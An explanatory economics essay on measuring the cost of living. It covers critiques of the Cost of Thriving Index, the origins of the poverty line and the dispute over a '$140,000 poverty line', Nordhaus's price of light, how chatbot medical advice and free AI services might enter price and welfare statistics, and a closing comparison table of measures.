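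Winship and Horpedahl's corrections for insurance and taxes are convincing, because a family budget should reflect what the family actually pays and takes home. Their quality adjustment is more debatable. *On the Cost of Thriving Index* argues that it treats a better product as a cheaper one, although a better standard basket doesn't lower the cost of taking part in ordinary life. Much depends on whether the older, cheaper version is still sold. A family can choose a used car or a smaller flat, but no insurer sells a policy that covers only the medicine of 1985.

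Winship and Horpedahl would rather drop Cass's index altogether. With the usual inflation adjustment, the median man's earnings rose 19% before tax and 34% after tax between 1985 and 2022, while Cass's figures imply that what those earnings can buy fell 36%.

Horpedahl has since updated Cass's index using the original method, without the corrections. *Are Americans Thriving Under Trump?* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) gives 65 weeks for 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024 but more than in any year before 2024. Adjusted by the consumer price index, the same group of men earned about 4% more in 2025 than in 2019 or 2022.

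### Three times a food budget

The American poverty line began as a measure of food costs. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, started from a 1955 finding that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. She took an official diet meant for emergencies, when money was short, and multiplied its cost by three:

poverty line = cost of a minimum diet ÷ share of income spent on food

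For a non-farm family of four in 1963, this gave $3,165, or about $1,055 for food and twice that for everything else. The government adopted her method in 1969, as AEI's *How Not to Redefine Poverty* (2025) recounts, and has since raised the thresholds only in line with consumer prices, without ever recalculating the diet or the multiplier. In 2024 the threshold for two adults and two children was $31,812, and 10.6% of Americans were below their family's threshold, compared with 19.5% in 1963.

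Orshansky called her thresholds "arbitrary, but not unreasonable". Their main weakness today is that the government compares them with cash income before tax, so food assistance and tax credits lift nobody out of poverty in these statistics. Winship cites a study by Richard Burkhauser and colleagues that counts those resources and uses a better price index. In that study, poverty falls from the same 19.5% in 1963 to 1.6% by 2019.

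### Michael Green's multiplier

In November 2025 the investment manager Michael Green argued in *The Valley of Death* (Green 2025) that the poverty line had become meaningless. He accepted that Orshansky's rule made sense in 1963, when rent was modest, health insurance cost around $10 a month and few families paid for childcare, but he then applied her formula to current spending. By his figures, most families now spend only 5–7% of their budget on food at home, so the multiplier should be about 16 and the poverty line for a family of four about $140,000.

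Noahpinion's *The "$140,000 poverty line" is very silly*, by the economist Noah Smith, shows that the numbers don't fit together. Green started from the $31,200 that agencies use to decide who qualifies for benefits, which implies a food budget of $10,400. Multiplying that by 16 gives $166,400. More importantly, Orshansky's third covered all food, including restaurant meals, and Green's share covers only groceries. Americans spend about 12.9% of their budgets on all food, which gives

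$10,400 ÷ 0.129 = $80,620

Correcting the food share does not rescue the method. Replacing the share in the formula with what it stands for gives

updated line = average total spending × (cost of a minimum diet ÷ average spending on food)

The line is therefore a multiple of average spending. If everyone became twice as rich and ate the same food, the poverty line would double, however comfortable the families below it had become. Winship makes the same point using 1901, when food took 42.5% of spending. That share would put today's line at only $24,470, which would imply that people were closer to comfort when most homes had no electricity. Smith notes that the poorest Americans still spend about a third of their income on food, and using their share in the formula would bring the multiplier back to three.

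Green also added up a budget for two working parents and two children, which came to $136,500 before tax. The largest items were childcare at $32,773, housing at $23,267 and "other essentials" at $21,857. In *Apocalypse Not*, Winship traces the figures to MIT's Living Wage Calculator. The "other essentials" include $8,810 for things like entertainment, hobbies and pets.

In *The Poverty Line is Not $140,000* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), Horpedahl objects that Green treated average spending as the least a family needs. Married couples with children had a median income of $132,959 in 2024, so a $140,000 line would count most of them as poor. He also points out that full-time childcare lasts about five years per child, but Green's budget includes it every year, at prices from one expensive county in New Jersey. Childcare costs around $10,000 a child in Texas and Florida.

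One reader replied that many parents don't pay for childcare because they can't afford it, so they rely on other mothers, leave children at home alone or make older siblings look after them. This is a fair criticism of any measure that uses spending to estimate need, and it applies to both Green and Green's critics. AEI's *The Real Math of Survival?* (2025) reports that even married couples whose children are all under six devote less than 5% of their spending to childcare, but that average includes both families who prefer to stay at home and families who have no choice.

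Green later largely conceded that $140,000 was a poor choice for a national poverty line, though he kept his other concerns. Reason's *The Poverty Line Isn't a Vibe* (2025) accuses him of redefining poverty as having to make difficult trade-offs. *The $140,000 Question* finds neither his number nor the official one useful for deciding whether people can get by.

The US Census Bureau publishes an alternative, the Supplemental Poverty Measure. Its thresholds cover food, clothing, housing and utilities, and vary with local housing costs. For a family of four, they range from about $35,000 in Little Rock, Arkansas, to almost $60,000 for renters in San Jose, California. The Bureau counts benefits and tax credits as income, and subtracts taxes and what families spend on medical care and childcare. By this measure, 12.9% of Americans were poor in 2024. The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity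 sets a higher standard, which includes work clothes and basic leisure. CBS News reports that the lowest-earning households averaged $38,000 in 2023 and would have needed $67,000 to meet it.

Orshansky's original rule would set the poverty line too low if AI made food much cheaper but left other costs unchanged. Suppose the $10,400 food budget halved to $5,200. Three times that is $15,600, but the family would still need $20,800 for everything else, or $26,000 in total. The official line would avoid this problem because the government adjusts it for consumer prices instead of the food budget.

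### Lamps and lumens

Anyone building a broad measure has to decide what counts as the same product when the product changes. The economist William Nordhaus chose artificial light as the clearest case he could find, because people have always wanted the same thing from it. He measured it in lumens, a unit of brightness. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood in front of a light meter, then lit a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil.

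An ordinary price index tracks the prices of lamps or fuels rather than the price of light, so it has the same weakness as the simple index of AI prices. Suppose a candle and a new electric bulb both cost $1 an hour, but the candle gives 13 lumens and the bulb gives 1,300. The index shows no change, although the price of a lumen has fallen by 99%.

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. If such an index showed no change, the true price would have fallen by about 99.9%. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood once produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, 60 hours of pay bought 52 years of light from such a bulb.

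A later study of Britain, *Seven centuries of energy services*, also found that lighting in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, while each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore at most roughly doubled, while income per person rose 15-fold. People took most of the gain as more light rather than as money for other bills.

Nordhaus concluded that official figures may have understated the growth in real wages considerably. The size of the understatement depends on how many products resemble light. A haircut is much the same service as it was in 1800, so tracking its price produces no comparable error. Light was also unusually easy to measure, because one number captures most of what people want from a lamp, although a wood fire also provides heat for warmth and cooking.

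### A chatbot instead of a doctor's visit

Medical advice has no lumen. Suppose a visit to a clinic costs $130, and a chatbot will answer a question about a rash for almost nothing. Statisticians could treat the change in three ways:

- They could count the chatbot as a separate product. Visits still cost $130, so medical prices don't change.
- They could count it as the same service, which makes the price of advice fall by nearly 100%. But a chatbot can't feel a lump or take blood, and a doctor takes responsibility for a wrong diagnosis.
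- They could track the cost of a resolved health problem, which is the closest thing to a lumen. If the chatbot settles four problems in ten, the average cost falls from $130 to $78. If one of those four patients needed a doctor after all, it falls only to $91.

The last method is the most informative but the hardest to carry out, because it requires finding out which problems the chatbot really settled. It also leaves out the harm from a delayed diagnosis. None of these figures includes the patient's time, however. Time prices count only the hours of work needed to pay for a service, so they miss the time saved when a ten-minute conversation at home replaces a morning in a waiting room.

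The BBC uses travel as an example of an improvement in quality. When aeroplanes replaced ships, a ticket could cost twice as much, but it would be odd to record this as a doubling in price, because passengers paid extra to arrive in hours instead of days. AI could make the opposite mistake common. If a clinic replaces its nurses' telephone line with a chatbot and charges the same, the index shows a stable price, even if patients get worse help.

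The chatbot would affect Cass's index differently. If insured patients made fewer visits and competition forced insurers to pass on the saving, premiums would fall, and so would the number of weeks of work needed to cover the household's budget. The index would not show whether the patients were as healthy as before.

### Services with no price

A free service doesn't appear in the consumer price index, because statisticians weight each item by what households spend on it. Three quarters of the users in one American survey had no paid subscription to an AI tool. To estimate what these people gain, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They used the share who accepted each offer to estimate the least that users would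 take to go without the tools.

In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase came from new users, while value per user fell slightly after March.

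Half of users would have given up every chatbot for less than about $11 a month, so the gain is worth around $140 a year to the median user, compared with an average of about $1,500. These answers are hypothetical, since nobody gave up the tools. On the other hand, 12% of users refused $500, and the calculation caps their value at that amount.

Neither sum is money a household can spend. A person who would refuse $124 to give up a chatbot is better off for having it, but has no more money for rent or a dentist unless the chatbot replaces something they used to buy.

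Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, value free services by what they cost to provide, as official statistics do for government services. They treat the service as barter, in which the user gives attention or data in return, or tries a free version that serves as marketing for the paid one. Counting free content this way would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to American economic growth from 2022 to 2025, compared with 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022. These figures cover web search, online video and other free content as well as AI, but Nakamura and colleagues think AI probably explains the acceleration.

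These results give a rough idea of how much official inflation misses. Counting free content would have added 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in the quantity of output between 2015 and 2025, but only 0.03 points to growth in its dollar value. Measured prices across the economy would therefore have risen about 0.12 points a year more slowly. The omission is real but much too small to hide a general collapse in the cost of living.

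### What each measure would show

| Measure | What it counts as the price | Whose income it uses | AI-driven change it would show | Change it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Abundance Index | Official consumer price index | Average hourly pay in the private sector | Costs falling across most goods and services, whatever the inflation rate | Job losses, and free services |
| Simon Abundance Index | 50 raw commodities | Average hourly income in 42 countries | Cheaper farming and mining | Rent, care, teaching and repairs |
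| Cost-of-Thriving Index | Five large bills, with no quality adjustment | Median full-time pay of men aged 25 and over | Lower premiums, rents or college costs | Better treatment at the same premium, and savings on anything else |
| Official poverty rate | A 1963 food budget times three, raised with consumer prices | Each family's cash income before tax, including families without work | Lost wages that push families below the line | Food assistance and tax credits that replace those wages |
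| Supplemental Poverty Measure | Food, clothing, housing and utilities, adjusted for local housing costs | Each family's income after taxes, benefits, medical costs and childcare | Lost wages, higher rents, and benefits that offset them | Better quality, and gains to families well above the line |
| Survey value of free AI | The payment users would accept to give it up | None | Gains from chatbots that cost users nothing | Whether users can afford anything else |
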